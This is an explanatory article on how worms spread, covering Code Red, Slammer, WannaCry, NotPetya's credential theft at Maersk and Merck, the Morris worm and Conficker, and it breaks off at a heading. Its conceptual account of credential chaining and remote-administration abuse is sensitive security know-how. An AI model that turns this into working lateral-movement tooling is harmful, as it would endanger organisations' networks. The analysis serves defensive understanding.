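# How Stolen Credentials Let Self-Spreading Attacks Reach Patched Machines, from NotPetya to AI Agents

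## How exploit worms spread and why they run out of machines

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network, without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. The IADC Lexicon entry *Worm* gives the US government's definition: a "self-replicating, self-propagating, self-contained program that uses networking mechanisms to spread itself". The name dates from 1982, when John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto gave it to harmless programs that did maintenance on the office network. They took it from the "tapeworm" in a John Brunner novel.

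Most well-known worms get into a machine with an exploit, which is code or input that uses a software flaw to gain access the owner did not grant. A patch is a software update that removes the flaw, so the exploit no longer works on that machine. But a worm can also steal a credential and log in. A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer, such as a password, a stored derivative of one, a key, a token or a live session. Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation or in a set of connected services. It can use exploits, credentials or both. In June 2017, NotPetya used both and took over fully patched machines.

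Patching limits the spread of worms that need a software flaw. The limits on a worm that logs in with stolen credentials are less obvious, and they matter more now that attackers can use AI agents, which choose their own route through a network.

### The epidemic model

An exploit worm spreads much as an infectious disease does, and Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, borrowed the simplest model that epidemiologists have. It comes down to one equation:

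dI/dt = βI(N − I)/N

I is the number of infected machines and t is time, so dI/dt is the rate of new infections. N is the size of the vulnerable pool, meaning the reachable machines that have the flaw. N − I is the number of machines in the pool not yet infected, and (N − I)/N is their share of it. The contact rate, β, is the number of machines in the pool that one infected machine reaches per unit of time, including any already infected. The equation does not include machines without the flaw.

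Suppose one of 1,000 vulnerable machines is infected and β is 1 per hour. The middle column below shows the spread calculated in one-hour steps, which only roughly approximates the equation but is good enough to show the shape of the curve.

| Hour | Infected, from a pool of 1,000 | Infected, from a pool of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 |
| 8 | 226 | 25 |
| 10 | 641 | 54 |
| 12 | 983 | 110 |
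| 14 | 1,000 | 206 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 478 |

At first the number of infected machines nearly doubles every hour, because almost every vulnerable machine the worm reaches is not yet infected. New infections peak at about 240 in the tenth hour, fall to 16 in the thirteenth, and stop soon after. This slowing and stopping is called depletion, and it happens without anyone fighting off the worm. Every infected machine still probes as fast as it did at the start, but the probes land on machines that already have the worm or never had the flaw.

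The right-hand column shows the same worm after owners have patched half the pool in advance. The ceiling drops to 500, and the worm also spreads far more slowly because β is smaller. For a worm that picks its targets at random, Moore and colleagues write β = rN/2³², where r is the number of addresses an infected machine probes per unit of time and 2³², about 4.3 billion, is the number of addresses in the Internet's older numbering scheme. Halving N makes each probe half as likely to reach a vulnerable machine, so β falls to 0.5. After ten hours the worm has infected 54 machines instead of 641.

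### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server software. The security company eEye published the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared in mid-July but spread very little, because a mistake in its random number generator made every copy work through the same lists of addresses. Someone fixed the mistake, and on 19 July the new version began spreading quickly, although only the targeting had changed and the flaw and the pool of vulnerable machines were the same.

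Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, counted 359,104 infected machines in less than 14 hours, with more than 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. They mainly watched a block of unused addresses that made up one 256th of all Internet addresses. Nobody had a good reason to contact those addresses, so a machine that repeatedly tried to open web connections there was very probably infected. Over longer periods this method overcounts, because many providers give a computer a new address each time it connects. In two weeks of August the team saw two million addresses spreading the worm, but never more than about 143,000 at once.

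The July outbreak stopped at midnight UTC because the worm's code included a stopping time. Researchers disagree about whether the worm was running out of machines by then. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted essentially the same equation to the traffic at one site and concluded that Code Red had infected nearly all the susceptible machines some hours before midnight. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, estimated that it had infected only about 60% of the susceptible machines online at 19:00 UTC. They also pointed out that the worm's scanning fell during the last few hours before midnight, which the simple model cannot reproduce because it assumes that infected machines stay infected and keep probing at the same rate. Their own model accounts for people patching, cleaning and filtering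 during the outbreak, and for congestion that slows the worm. It fits the data better, so it is doubtful that the July outbreak slowed only because the worm ran out of machines.

The August outbreak is a clearer example of a worm running out of machines. Computers with wrong clocks had kept the worm running, and on 1 August it began to spread again. For several hours it infected more than 20,000 new machines an hour. After about 17:00 UTC, new infections fell as fewer vulnerable machines were left to infect.

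Patching had also considerably shrunk the pool of vulnerable machines by then, though estimates of how much differ a good deal. Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses in the first day of the August outbreak, 23% fewer than in July. They also tested a random 10,000 of the July victims every day, and found that about 32% had the patch when the worm returned. Staniford and colleagues estimated that each infected server found about 1.8 others an hour early in the July outbreak, but about 0.7 in August. Since the worm's code was the same, they inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems. The daily survey is probably the best guide because it checked machines directly, although it covered only those infected in July.

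It took an outbreak to get people to patch their machines. In the last week of July, when Code Red was widely covered in the news and expected to return, the share of patched machines grew by about 1.5% a day. After the worm returned, that share rose from 32% to 64%. Restarting a computer removed Code Red, which existed only in memory, but the next probe could infect the machine again if it was still unpatched. Some machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch.

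Slammer, in January 2003, left no time for any of this. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, SQL Server, which David Litchfield had found the previous July and for which Microsoft already had a patch. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and treat about 75,000 as a minimum. The worm reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. In the early phase the infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. For Code Red they give a doubling time of 37 minutes. (The rate that Staniford and colleagues fitted would make it about 23.)

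The difference came from how the two worms sent their probes. Code Red had to open a connection and wait for a reply before it could send its code, and most random addresses never reply. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. After about three minutes the worm was sending 55 million probes a second across the Internet, and the resulting congestion began to slow its growth before a shortage of vulnerable machines did. Slammer still soon infected nearly all the vulnerable machines, but there were only about a fifth as many of them as Code Red had found.

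Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. The filters relieved the congestion, but Moore and colleagues found that they did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every susceptible machine. Patching is slower than filtering. Writing and testing a patch takes days, and after Code Red most owners took sixteen days to install one that already existed. Patching therefore helps against a fast worm mainly when it is done before the outbreak.

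Zou and colleagues describe an older epidemic model, by Kermack and McKendrick, in which infected individuals recover or die at a steady rate. Below a certain number of susceptible individuals there is no epidemic, because the average infected individual recovers or dies before passing the infection on. For worms, this means that if enough owners have patched their machines and the rest clean up infections reasonably fast, an outbreak dies out before it reaches every vulnerable machine.

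### WannaCry and a patch two months old

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, and it could spread by itself. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report on what happened to the health service by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

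WannaCry spread with one exploit, EternalBlue. The US National Security Agency had developed EternalBlue and kept the flaw it used secret for years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers got hold of the code and published it in April 2017. The flaw was in SMB, the protocol that Windows machines use to share files and printers. Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017) explains that an attacker could run code on an SMB server by sending it a specially crafted message. Microsoft released that document with the patch on 14 March, a month before the leak and two months before WannaCry.

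The worm probed both the local network and random Internet addresses. Microsoft (2017) found that the worm's exploit code worked only against unpatched copies of Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 and earlier systems. In the model, N was the number of such machines that an infected computer could reach over SMB, and installing the update permanently removed a machine from that number.

The National Audit Office reported that every infected organisation in the English health service had unpatched or unsupported Windows machines, and that most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install it, but central bodies had no formal way to check whether they did. The worm locked staff out of devices at 34 hospital trusts and 595 general practices. Firewalls that blocked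 the worm's traffic from outside would also have protected these organisations, patched or not, by removing their machines from N, which counts only machines the worm can reach.

On the day of the attack, Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) announced free patches for Windows XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003, a step the company called "highly unusual." Until then, only customers with special support contracts could get these patches. Releasing them to everyone was an attempt to shrink N in the middle of an outbreak.

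A kill switch stopped WannaCry before it ran out of machines, however. Each copy first tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it shut down if the connection succeeded. A security researcher registered the address that evening, and from then on new copies shut themselves down. Between 15 May and mid-September the health service found another 92 organisations whose systems had been contacting the address. Some of those contacts may have come from security staff running checks. The others were probably infections that the switch had made harmless, so a good part of the pool of vulnerable machines was still there.

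### What a patch leaves alone

None of these three worms needed a password. Each depended on one flaw in one kind of software, so a machine without that flaw was safe from the worm. Unlike such a flaw, login access is something the owner wants.

An ordinary user's account on a Windows computer can open that person's files and run the usual programs. An account with administrator rights can also install software, change security settings and read other users' files. In an organisation with 5,000 computers, technicians cannot visit every desk, so they use these rights over the network, which is called remote administration. Most large Windows networks also have domain administrators, whose accounts control all or nearly all of the machines.

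Organisations also let one login open many systems because it's convenient. With single sign-on, staff prove their identity once, and a central system then confirms it to the mail server, the file store and the payroll site. People have fewer passwords to forget, and when someone leaves, the organisation can close one account instead of thirty. Some logins are shared across machines. A backup program may use one account on every server it copies, and a technician who sets up hundreds of laptops from a single template may leave the same local administrator password on all of them. This is a weakness, but it saves a lot of work. Even patching depends on this kind of broad access, because a system that installs an update on 5,000 machines overnight needs administrator rights on all of them.

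A patch corrects faulty code. The March 2017 update changed how Windows handled a malformed SMB message, but not who could log in or what they could do afterwards. It had to leave that access in place, because nobody would install an update that locked out the administrators. A password check only compares the password it receives with the one on record, so a stolen password works as well as one typed by its owner.

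Microsoft has described an attack that ran through legitimate administrative mechanisms the victim already trusted. It reports that intruders increasingly use such systems instead of noisy exploits and custom tools. This attack was not a worm, but a worm could use the same access.

In the epidemic model, it isn't obvious what N should be for a worm that can log in with stolen passwords. N counts the machines with a flaw. The worm runs out of these machines as it spreads, and patching leaves fewer of them. But an administrator's password works on both patched and unpatched machines, and any machine it opens may hold other people's passwords, which open more machines. The number of machines within reach could therefore grow as the worm spreads.

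## NotPetya: an exploit combined with stolen logins

NotPetya began spreading on Tuesday 27 June 2017, about six weeks after WannaCry. It used the same exploit, for which Microsoft had released a patch more than three months earlier, and also stole logins from the machines it infected.

Researchers chose the name NotPetya to distinguish the program from Petya, an older piece of ransomware that it resembled, though Microsoft and others kept calling the new program Petya. NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, but its makers built it to destroy data. *Petya Ransomware*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, attributes NotPetya to the Russian military. NotPetya encrypted computers in at least 65 countries, according to *Precursor Analysis* (2025), a case study from CyOTE, a US programme on the security of industrial systems.

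### From a tax program to a whole network

NotPetya got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies use to file taxes in Ukraine. About a million businesses used it, or 80% of those in the country, according to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). The attackers reportedly broke into the company that makes M.E.Doc through an employee's stolen password and a server that nobody had updated in four years. By 14 April they had reached its programmers' systems, according to CISA. They then hid a backdoor, a concealed way in, in M.E.Doc's updates.

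NotPetya hit the drug company Merck, which later sued its insurers over the losses. According to Merck's internal investigation, quoted by the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a company server in Ukraine received the malicious updates because it automatically checked for new versions of M.E.Doc. For some time before 27 June, the attackers could send that server instructions and collect information from it in traffic that looked like routine update checks. At about 10:30 GMT on the 27th, Microsoft saw M.E.Doc's updater start NotPetya.

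It also gave NotPetya many starting points. MalwareTech's *Petya Ransomware Attack* (2017), a post by the researcher who had registered WannaCry's kill-switch address, contrasts the two outbreaks. WannaCry probably started on a few computers and spread rapidly from there, while NotPetya started on many at once and then spread through each one's local network.

Once NotPetya was running on a machine, it looked for others to infect by retrieving the list of computers Windows had on record for the same network. If it had reached one of the servers that assign network addresses, it could also get a list of the machines that had received one, a technique that Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* singles out as new. eSentire's *A Closer Look at Petya's/NotPetya's Network Spreading Code* adds that it targeted any machine the infected computer had an open connection to, even one outside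 the local network. NotPetya was therefore working from lists of machines that mostly existed, rather than guessing Internet addresses at random as some worms do.

It then needed rights on each of those machines, and it had two ways of getting them.

One way NotPetya spread was through EternalBlue, the SMB exploit that WannaCry had used, which let it run code on an unpatched machine without logging in. It also carried a second leaked exploit, EternalRomance. Microsoft's March update blocked both.

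NotPetya's second way of spreading was to log in as somebody else. When a person logs in to a Windows computer, the computer keeps proof of the login in memory so that the person doesn't have to retype a password for every shared folder and printer. A program with administrator rights on that computer can read this proof. In 2011 a French programmer, Benjamin Delpy, wrote a tool called Mimikatz to demonstrate the problem. According to Steinberg and colleagues, a Windows feature called WDigest kept users' encrypted passwords in memory along with the key to decrypt them. Microsoft at first dismissed the problem, arguing that an attacker who could read that part of memory must already have stolen somebody's login. That is roughly true, but the logins in one machine's memory can belong to other people and open other machines, which is why the technique is so useful to a worm.

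NotPetya carried a tool that took logins from memory and shared code with Mimikatz. It could also act through a user's open session without learning the password. Suppose a technician with administrator rights on 300 laptops logs in to an unpatched reception computer to set up a printer. NotPetya gets in with the exploit, takes the technician's login from memory, and can then log in to all 300 laptops, patched or not. If someone with wider rights is logged in on one of the laptops, it can take that login too and spread further. Spreading this way is called credential chaining.

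Gofman, a security researcher at Microsoft, ran NotPetya in a lab and found that each copy tried only the account it was already running under and one other, apparently the last one in memory. A few stolen accounts were evidently enough for it to spread if they had broad permissions.

Once NotPetya had a valid login for a machine, it still needed a way to start a program there. It copied itself to the machine through ordinary file sharing, then started the copy with one of two everyday administrative tools, PsExec or WMI. PsExec is a Microsoft utility for running programs on a remote computer, and WMI is a part of Windows for managing machines over the network. Because the login was valid, this worked on patched machines without any software malfunctioning.

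Finally, NotPetya encrypted the computer's files, scheduled a restart for 10 to 60 minutes later, and kept spreading until then. If it had full administrator rights, it had also altered the part of the disk that starts Windows, so the machine never started normally again. The victim then saw a ransom demand and a personal code to quote when paying. CISA found no evidence that this code was related to the encryption key, so the attackers probably could not have restored the files even if the victim paid.

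### How much of the spread came from stolen logins

The best-known evidence is in Microsoft's February 2018 overview. It reports that, in the attacks Microsoft investigated, NotPetya spread mostly by impersonating logged-in users rather than by exploiting the flaw. One organisation had installed the March update on 97% of its computers, but NotPetya still infected it "enterprise-wide".

Microsoft gave no counts, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%. The overview also doesn't say how many organisations the company looked at or how investigators decided which route had infected a given machine. The sample was Microsoft's own cases, which were probably weighted towards large companies with centrally managed Windows networks, where one administrator's login gives access to the most machines.

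Microsoft suggests that the exploit's share was low because organisations had rushed to install the update after WannaCry. If NotPetya had come out in April, before that rush, the exploit might have accounted for most of the spread. The finding therefore applies to networks in late June 2017 and doesn't show which method spreads further in general.

Sources disagree about which method NotPetya tried first. Microsoft's *Update on Petya malware attacks* (2017), an early statement, described the exploit as the first attempt and stolen logins as the fallback. Gofman later analysed the worm's network behaviour and reported that it used the exploit only when the other steps had failed. CISA also lists stolen logins as the first method and in most cases the most effective. The later analyses are probably right. If so, a machine that either method could have opened would usually count as a login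 infection, which makes the exploit look less effective than it was.

None of this weakens the 97% case much. The exploit alone could have infected at most 3% of that organisation's endpoints. If "enterprise-wide" means anything close to most of the machines, NotPetya must have used stolen logins to reach nearly all the machines it infected.

The exploit mattered even where few machines lacked the patch. In June 2017 a client asked the British security company NCC Group to build a harmless copy of NotPetya, called EternalGlue, and run it on the client's real network. Brough's *EternalGlue revisited* describes the first successful run, on an engineering network cut off from the rest of the business. EternalGlue started on one machine with low privileges and found three unpatched machines, where the exploit gave it full rights. Within ten minutes it had used stolen credentials to spread through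 the whole department, and two minutes later it had taken over the domain controller, the server that checks everyone's logins. By the time the client stopped the test after 45 minutes, it had infected all 107 machines. Three machines out of 107 is just under 3%, close to the unpatched share in Microsoft's example, although Brough doesn't say whether the other 104 all had the patch.

A second run, on the client's corporate network, went more slowly. The worm took half an hour to find an unpatched computer, which was in Switzerland. A security setting then held it back until a configuration mistake in a software development network let it take over more than 200 machines in 15 minutes.

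The exploit opened only three machines in that first test, but without them the worm would have had no administrator's login to steal. Two of the researchers who built EternalGlue told a conference that the login phase started only after a successful exploit, and that on a fully patched network the worm "will not get through anything", Infosecurity Magazine reported. The apparent contradiction with Microsoft probably comes from where the worm starts. From an ordinary user's account it cannot read other people's logins, so it needs the exploit to gain rights on at least one machine. The researchers also found that the worm did not spread to standard users who lacked administrator rights on their own computers, and that it spread everywhere when it had what they called "God rights".

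Stolen logins can also be more reliable than an exploit. Whitehouse (2017) wrote in *EternalGlue part one* that attempts to exploit the EternalBlue flaw can succeed as rarely as one time in ten, because they interfere with the core of the operating system and are sometimes unstable. So the exploit might fail even on an unpatched machine where a valid password would have worked.

### Maersk

A.P. Moller-Maersk, the Danish shipping company, used M.E.Doc to file taxes in Ukraine. In 2017 it ran 76 ports and about 800 vessels, nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity.

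Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* covers a 2019 London talk by Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief. Banks said that the company had patched "appropriately" against EternalBlue. M.E.Doc ran on a server that Maersk was about to move to the cloud. The day before the attack, a domain administrator logged on to that server, inventoried it and logged off. The first credential NotPetya stole there was the administrator's, which gave it control of practically every Windows machine in the company. By Banks's account, it "basically ran out of things to infect" within seven minutes, after infecting 55,000 user machines and 7,000 servers.

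A worm that spreads by logging in can run out of machines to infect, just as Code Red did. But at Maersk, the worm could log in to every machine that the administrator's account could open, and patching had not reduced their number.

Banks also said that Maersk had 6,200 servers and lost about 3,500 of them, which doesn't fit with 7,000 infected, so the numbers are rough. The logoff is puzzling too, because Microsoft's overview says that NotPetya compromised only accounts with an active session. The explanation may be that Windows, particularly in older versions, could keep credentials in memory after a user had logged off, but nobody has published the records that would settle the question.

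Whether Maersk was fully patched is also open to doubt. Maersk told shareholders in its *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017) that updates to Windows and its antivirus software "were not an effective protection in this case", but it had an obvious reason to say so after losing its network. Steinberg and colleagues, who draw heavily on the journalist Andy Greenberg's reporting, write that some of its servers had been running Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported, and that Maersk's IT executives had warned about patching and the weak separation between parts of the network. Both accounts can be true, since the network had more than 60,000 machines. Banks's stolen administrator login explains the speed of the spread better than some old servers do, because the exploit would still have failed on all the patched machines.

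Seven minutes is believable because NotPetya spread similarly fast at Merck. According to the Appellate Division's opinion, it infected about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes, and more than 40,000 in the end. That is roughly 110 machines a second at first and about 48 a second over the next three and a half minutes.

The malware spread faster than people could respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* reports a later talk in which Banks described the morning. Maersk's operations centre in Britain noticed that some offices had not started work when they should have, and that people already at work were dropping off the network. Banks checked for public holidays and bad weather, then ordered the whole network shut down. Banks said the shutdown took six to eight hours, though Steinberg and colleagues give about two. Support staff later checked the Copenhagen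 office and found that eight of 3,492 computers still worked.

Maersk's most serious loss was its domain controllers, of which it had about 150 around the world. They held the company's directory, which records every account and what it may use, and without it staff could not log in to the systems they were trying to restore. Each controller held a copy of the same data so that the others could rebuild it if it failed, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. A domain administrator's login opens every controller, so a worm with that login can take them all down within minutes.

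One domain controller survived because of a power cut. Maersk's security chief, Andy Powell, and Banks both placed it in Lagos, Powell according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*. Steinberg and colleagues place it in Ghana and say an employee carried the data to Nigeria, where a colleague took it on to Britain. That handover may explain why the accounts differ. They all agree that the office was offline when NotPetya came through and that the company flew the data to Europe. Banks thought having the data saved as much as four weeks.

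Maersk had to close 17 of its ports for a time. Lorries queued at the gates, refrigerated containers needed temporary power, and staff took orders over WhatsApp and private Gmail accounts. By 29 June, customers with existing accounts could book again. Banks said Microsoft had broken the encryption, but only one device at a time, which was too slow to help. Maersk therefore rebuilt its Windows systems from scratch. It planned to send out the new installation on USB sticks, but no shop had enough of them. Rebuilding 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs took ten days, and full recovery took two to three months.

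The company first put the cost at $200 million to $300 million. In 2019 Banks said it had lost $350 million in revenue, and in 2025 put the cost at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. Merck lost $870 million, and FedEx's European subsidiary lost about $400 million. The White House estimated the total for all victims at $10 billion.

### Where the spread stopped, and how it crossed between companies

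At a previous employer of Banks's in the payments industry, staff had to request administrator rights and got them only for a limited period. If Maersk had worked that way, Banks thought, NotPetya would have hit 400 or 500 machines instead of 55,000. This is one executive's estimate with no calculation behind it, but it fits the EternalGlue tests, in which the worm failed to spread among users without administrator rights. If nobody with wide rights has logged in to the machines a worm can reach, it can steal only logins that give little access.

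A stolen login is also useless on a system that doesn't recognise the account. Six of Maersk's nine businesses, including all those in oil and drilling, carried on as normal. Maersk didn't say in its report whether they had separate accounts, separate networks or both. NotPetya didn't touch cloud services either, but staff at several victims still couldn't get into Office 365, Microsoft's online email and document service, because single sign-on relied on the company's own ruined directory to confirm who they were.

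Cutting the network link was the crudest protection, but it worked regardless of the state of the machines behind it. An accidental disconnection saved the domain controller in Africa. ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks* reports that Microsoft's security chief, Bret Arsenault, learned early on 27 June that a supplier's device in Ukraine was infected, and disconnected the whole country from the company's network. It was the last week of Microsoft's financial year, a bad time to interfere with the network, and Arsenault recalled having seconds to decide.

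Most infections outside Ukraine seem to have spread through companies' internal networks. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, noted at the time that the malware was crossing borders within the networks of international organisations with Ukrainian offices. One server running the tax program at a Ukrainian branch was enough to infect the head office if the server shared a network and administrators with it.

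NotPetya spread from one company to another in at least one well-documented case. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, had a permanent link to Nuance, its supplier of dictation software for doctors. The link was a virtual private network, an encrypted connection that lets two organisations' computers communicate as if they were on the same premises. NotPetya encrypted 14,800 servers and 26,000 workstations at Nuance, according to HIPAA Journal, and passed over the link to the hospitals. Laboratories and X-ray machines stopped working, and the hospitals had to send some patients elsewhere. Heritage Valley sued Nuance and lost. Its claim about the route rested on forensic analysis of two independent sets of data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Judge throws out Heritage Valley Health System's lawsuit against Nuance*.

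Neither source says whether NotPetya used an exploit or a login to get into the first Heritage Valley machine. A Nuance administrator's account would not normally work at a customer's hospital, so an exploit against an unpatched machine at the hospital end of the link is perhaps more likely. But the two organisations may have set up a shared account for maintaining the software. In either case, the worm needed the connection between them, and once across it could start collecting the hospitals' own logins.

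### Why the comparison with WannaCry is difficult

WannaCry is the obvious comparison because it used the same exploit but stole no credentials. Even if NotPetya had infected far more machines, that would not show how much the stolen logins added, because the two attacks differed in many other ways.

| | WannaCry, May 2017 | NotPetya, June 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Ways into the next machine | Exploit | Exploit and stolen logins |
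| Starting points | Probably a few computers | Many M.E.Doc users at once |
| Where it looked for targets | Local network and random Internet addresses | The victim's own network and machines connected to it |
| What cut it short | A kill switch, the same evening | A restart 10 to 60 minutes after infection |
| State of patching | Two months after the patch | After the rush to patch that followed WannaCry |

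WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers. Microsoft's data showed that NotPetya infected fewer than 20,000, more than 70% of them in Ukraine, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*. Security MEA reported that Microsoft thought the attackers had limited NotPetya's reach deliberately, because each copy had so little time to spread before the machine restarted. Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya had no kill switch, the researcher Matt Suiche told Redmond Channel Partner (2017), but MalwareTech still expected few new infections more than an hour after the attack.

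The figure of 20,000 must be far below the true total, however. Maersk lost 49,000 laptops by Banks's count, Merck had more than 40,000 infected machines and Nuance had about 40,800, which comes to some 130,000 at those three companies alone. Microsoft's data presumably covered only machines that ran its own security software and sent a report before the restart. Big companies often use another firm's antivirus, so the count may have missed the networks where stolen logins did the most to spread NotPetya.

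Even a perfect count of infected machines would not show which method was stronger. WannaCry could attack any exposed machine on the Internet until the kill switch stopped it, while NotPetya mostly stayed within companies that had some connection to Ukraine. NotPetya's total depended heavily on which companies those were and how large their networks were. The same attack without stolen logins might have infected far fewer machines or only moderately fewer, depending on how many unpatched machines those companies had.

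The infected machines' operating systems are also weak evidence of how NotPetya spread. Most of the infected machines in Microsoft's data ran Windows 7, as in the WannaCry outbreak, and Microsoft notes that Windows 10 was not at risk from WannaCry. Windows 7 would probably have been near the top of the list whether the worm used the exploit or stolen logins, because it was still very common in offices and lacked some of the newer protections for logins in memory. Its prevalence could still mean that the exploit caused more of the infections than Microsoft's investigators believed.

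Damage is an even worse guide than victim counts. Steinberg and colleagues put losses at about $4 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Much of that gap may exist because NotPetya wiped domain controllers and online backups at large companies. It would have done the same damage to those machines if it had reached them by exploit alone.

Single organisations are more informative. In the English health service, WannaCry could not spread from unpatched machines to the patched ones beside them, but NotPetya did so at the organisation that had patched 97% of its endpoints. Measuring how much the stolen logins added in a typical network would require running the same worm through the same network twice, once without the ability to steal logins. NCC Group's client had asked for a copy that reported how it moved from each machine to the next, which could have helped measure this, but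 the published results give only totals and times, with no breakdown by method.

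## Morris, Conficker and Olympic Destroyer: other worms that logged in

NotPetya harvested credentials, meaning it took them from the memory of infected machines, and used them to log in to others. Other worms have guessed passwords or used trust between machines, where one computer accepts logins from another without a password. How far a worm spreads, and what stops it, depends on which kind of access it uses. All the worms below were scripted, meaning their authors fixed all their methods in advance.

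### The Morris worm: guessing and trust

Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on the evening of 2 November 1988, when the Internet linked about 60,000 computers. It ran only on Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers that used Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system or a relative of it. Spafford (1988) analysed three reconstructions of the code in *The Internet Worm Program* and found two exploits. One used a debugging option that many suppliers had left available in sendmail, the program that delivered mail. The other worked only on the VAX and used a flaw in finger, a service that gives out information about a machine's users.

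The worm also guessed passwords. Unix kept every user's password in scrambled form in a file that anyone on the machine could read. Nobody could unscramble a password directly, but a program could scramble a guess the same way and check whether the results matched. The worm first tried obvious choices, such as no password at all, the account name, or the user's first or last name. It then tried a built-in list of 432 words, and finally the dictionary stored on the machine. Spafford (1991) writes in *The Internet Worm Incident* that some sites reported it had quickly broken more than half of their passwords. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) point out in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that the wrong guesses didn't show up in security logs, because the worm checked them itself without using the login system.

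The worm guessed passwords for accounts on machines it had already infected, so the passwords were useful mainly for reaching other machines. Many users had accounts on several machines, and files in their home directories listed those machines. The worm read these files and tried the same password on each machine listed, since people often reuse passwords.

If that failed, the worm could exploit trust between machines. A user could list other machines and accounts from which to accept logins without a password, and an administrator could do the same for a whole machine. Suppose a physicist has accounts at a university and at a distant laboratory, and the laboratory's machine accepts logins from the university account. A worm that has guessed the university password can log in to the laboratory as the physicist without knowing the password there, however strong it is. The worm could also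 spread without guessing any password, by trying the machines that its current machine trusted. Trust was often mutual, so many of them would let it in.

Eichin and Rochlis criticised this system for trusting the machine instead of the person, which left an account open even when its owner was away. According to Microsoft, NotPetya needed somebody to be logged in, but the Morris worm could use the accounts of people who weren't. It didn't need administrator rights either, because any user could read the password file and an ordinary account was enough to run the worm and spread it.

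The worm got into a workstation at the MIT Statistics Center through a guest account with a weak password and a former staff member's leftover account, and from there infected every machine in the centre. Staff tried to remove it, but the machines kept reinfecting one another.

Nobody measured how much of the outbreak came from logins. For each target, the worm tried a trusted login first, then the finger flaw, then the mail flaw, and stopped when one worked. As with NotPetya, a machine open to several methods would usually have been infected through a login. But where Spafford's chronology says how the worm attacked a particular institution, the route was one of the two flaws. For example, the worm reached SRI, a research institute in California, through the mail flaw, and a physics machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts through finger from Cornell.

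On the afternoon of 3 November, staff at Purdue University found that the worm had reinfected machines on which they had already patched the mail program. This probably isn't good evidence that the worm got in with passwords, because the machines probably still had the finger flaw, which nobody at Purdue identified until that evening. At MIT, the worm also infected a machine with a safe mail program, and staff there traced the infection to finger.

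Even the size of the outbreak is uncertain. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines comes from a television interview at MIT, in which staff guessed that the worm had infected 10% of the institute's 2,000 computers. Reporters applied the same percentage to the whole Internet.

The defences against the Morris worm are better documented. Eichin and Rochlis judged that fixing the mail program, shutting down finger and replacing guessable passwords worked only in combination. Renaming the standard build programs was enough by itself, because the worm had to build part of itself on each new machine, whichever route it took. Disconnecting from the network also worked, but sites that did so missed the e-mails explaining the fixes.

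The Morris worm could run on only two makes of computer, which limited where it could spread by logging in as well as by using exploits. MIT staff watched it try to log in to a network router that did not run Unix, where the worm could not have run even with a valid password.

### Conficker before and after it used passwords

Conficker comes closer than NotPetya to a test of what logins add to an exploit, because its first version did not use them. In October 2008, Microsoft patched the Windows flaw that Conficker exploited, and the first version appeared in November. Batchelder, Bawany and colleagues (2012) write in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report, Volume 12* that this version spread poorly, mostly because so many people had already installed the update. Hundreds of millions of computers received the patch within weeks.

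In late December a second version appeared and spread quickly. It kept the exploit but also guessed administrators' passwords on shared folders and abused Autorun, a Windows feature that could start a program when somebody plugged in a USB stick. At its peak Conficker had infected an estimated seven million computers. The exploit is unlikely to explain why the second version spread faster than the first, since probably fewer machines were unpatched in December than in November. But the makers added password guessing and Autorun at the same time, so comparing the two versions doesn't show how much each contributed.

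Three years later, Conficker was still active. In the last quarter of 2011, Microsoft's security products detected it infecting or attacking 1.7 million computers, about 100,000 more than in the previous quarter, although its makers had released no new version for years. Microsoft (2012) noted in a blog post that the passwords it tried were well documented and included "admin", "test" and "12345".

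Conficker could also use the access of whoever was logged in to an infected computer. If that person could write to a shared folder on a server, so could the worm. Batchelder and colleagues describe a common sequence in which antivirus software cleans a shared folder and an infected computer puts the worm back the next time it connects. Investigators often traced the original infection to the backup system, where many organisations had relaxed security to make it run faster.

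### What Microsoft's 92% figure counted

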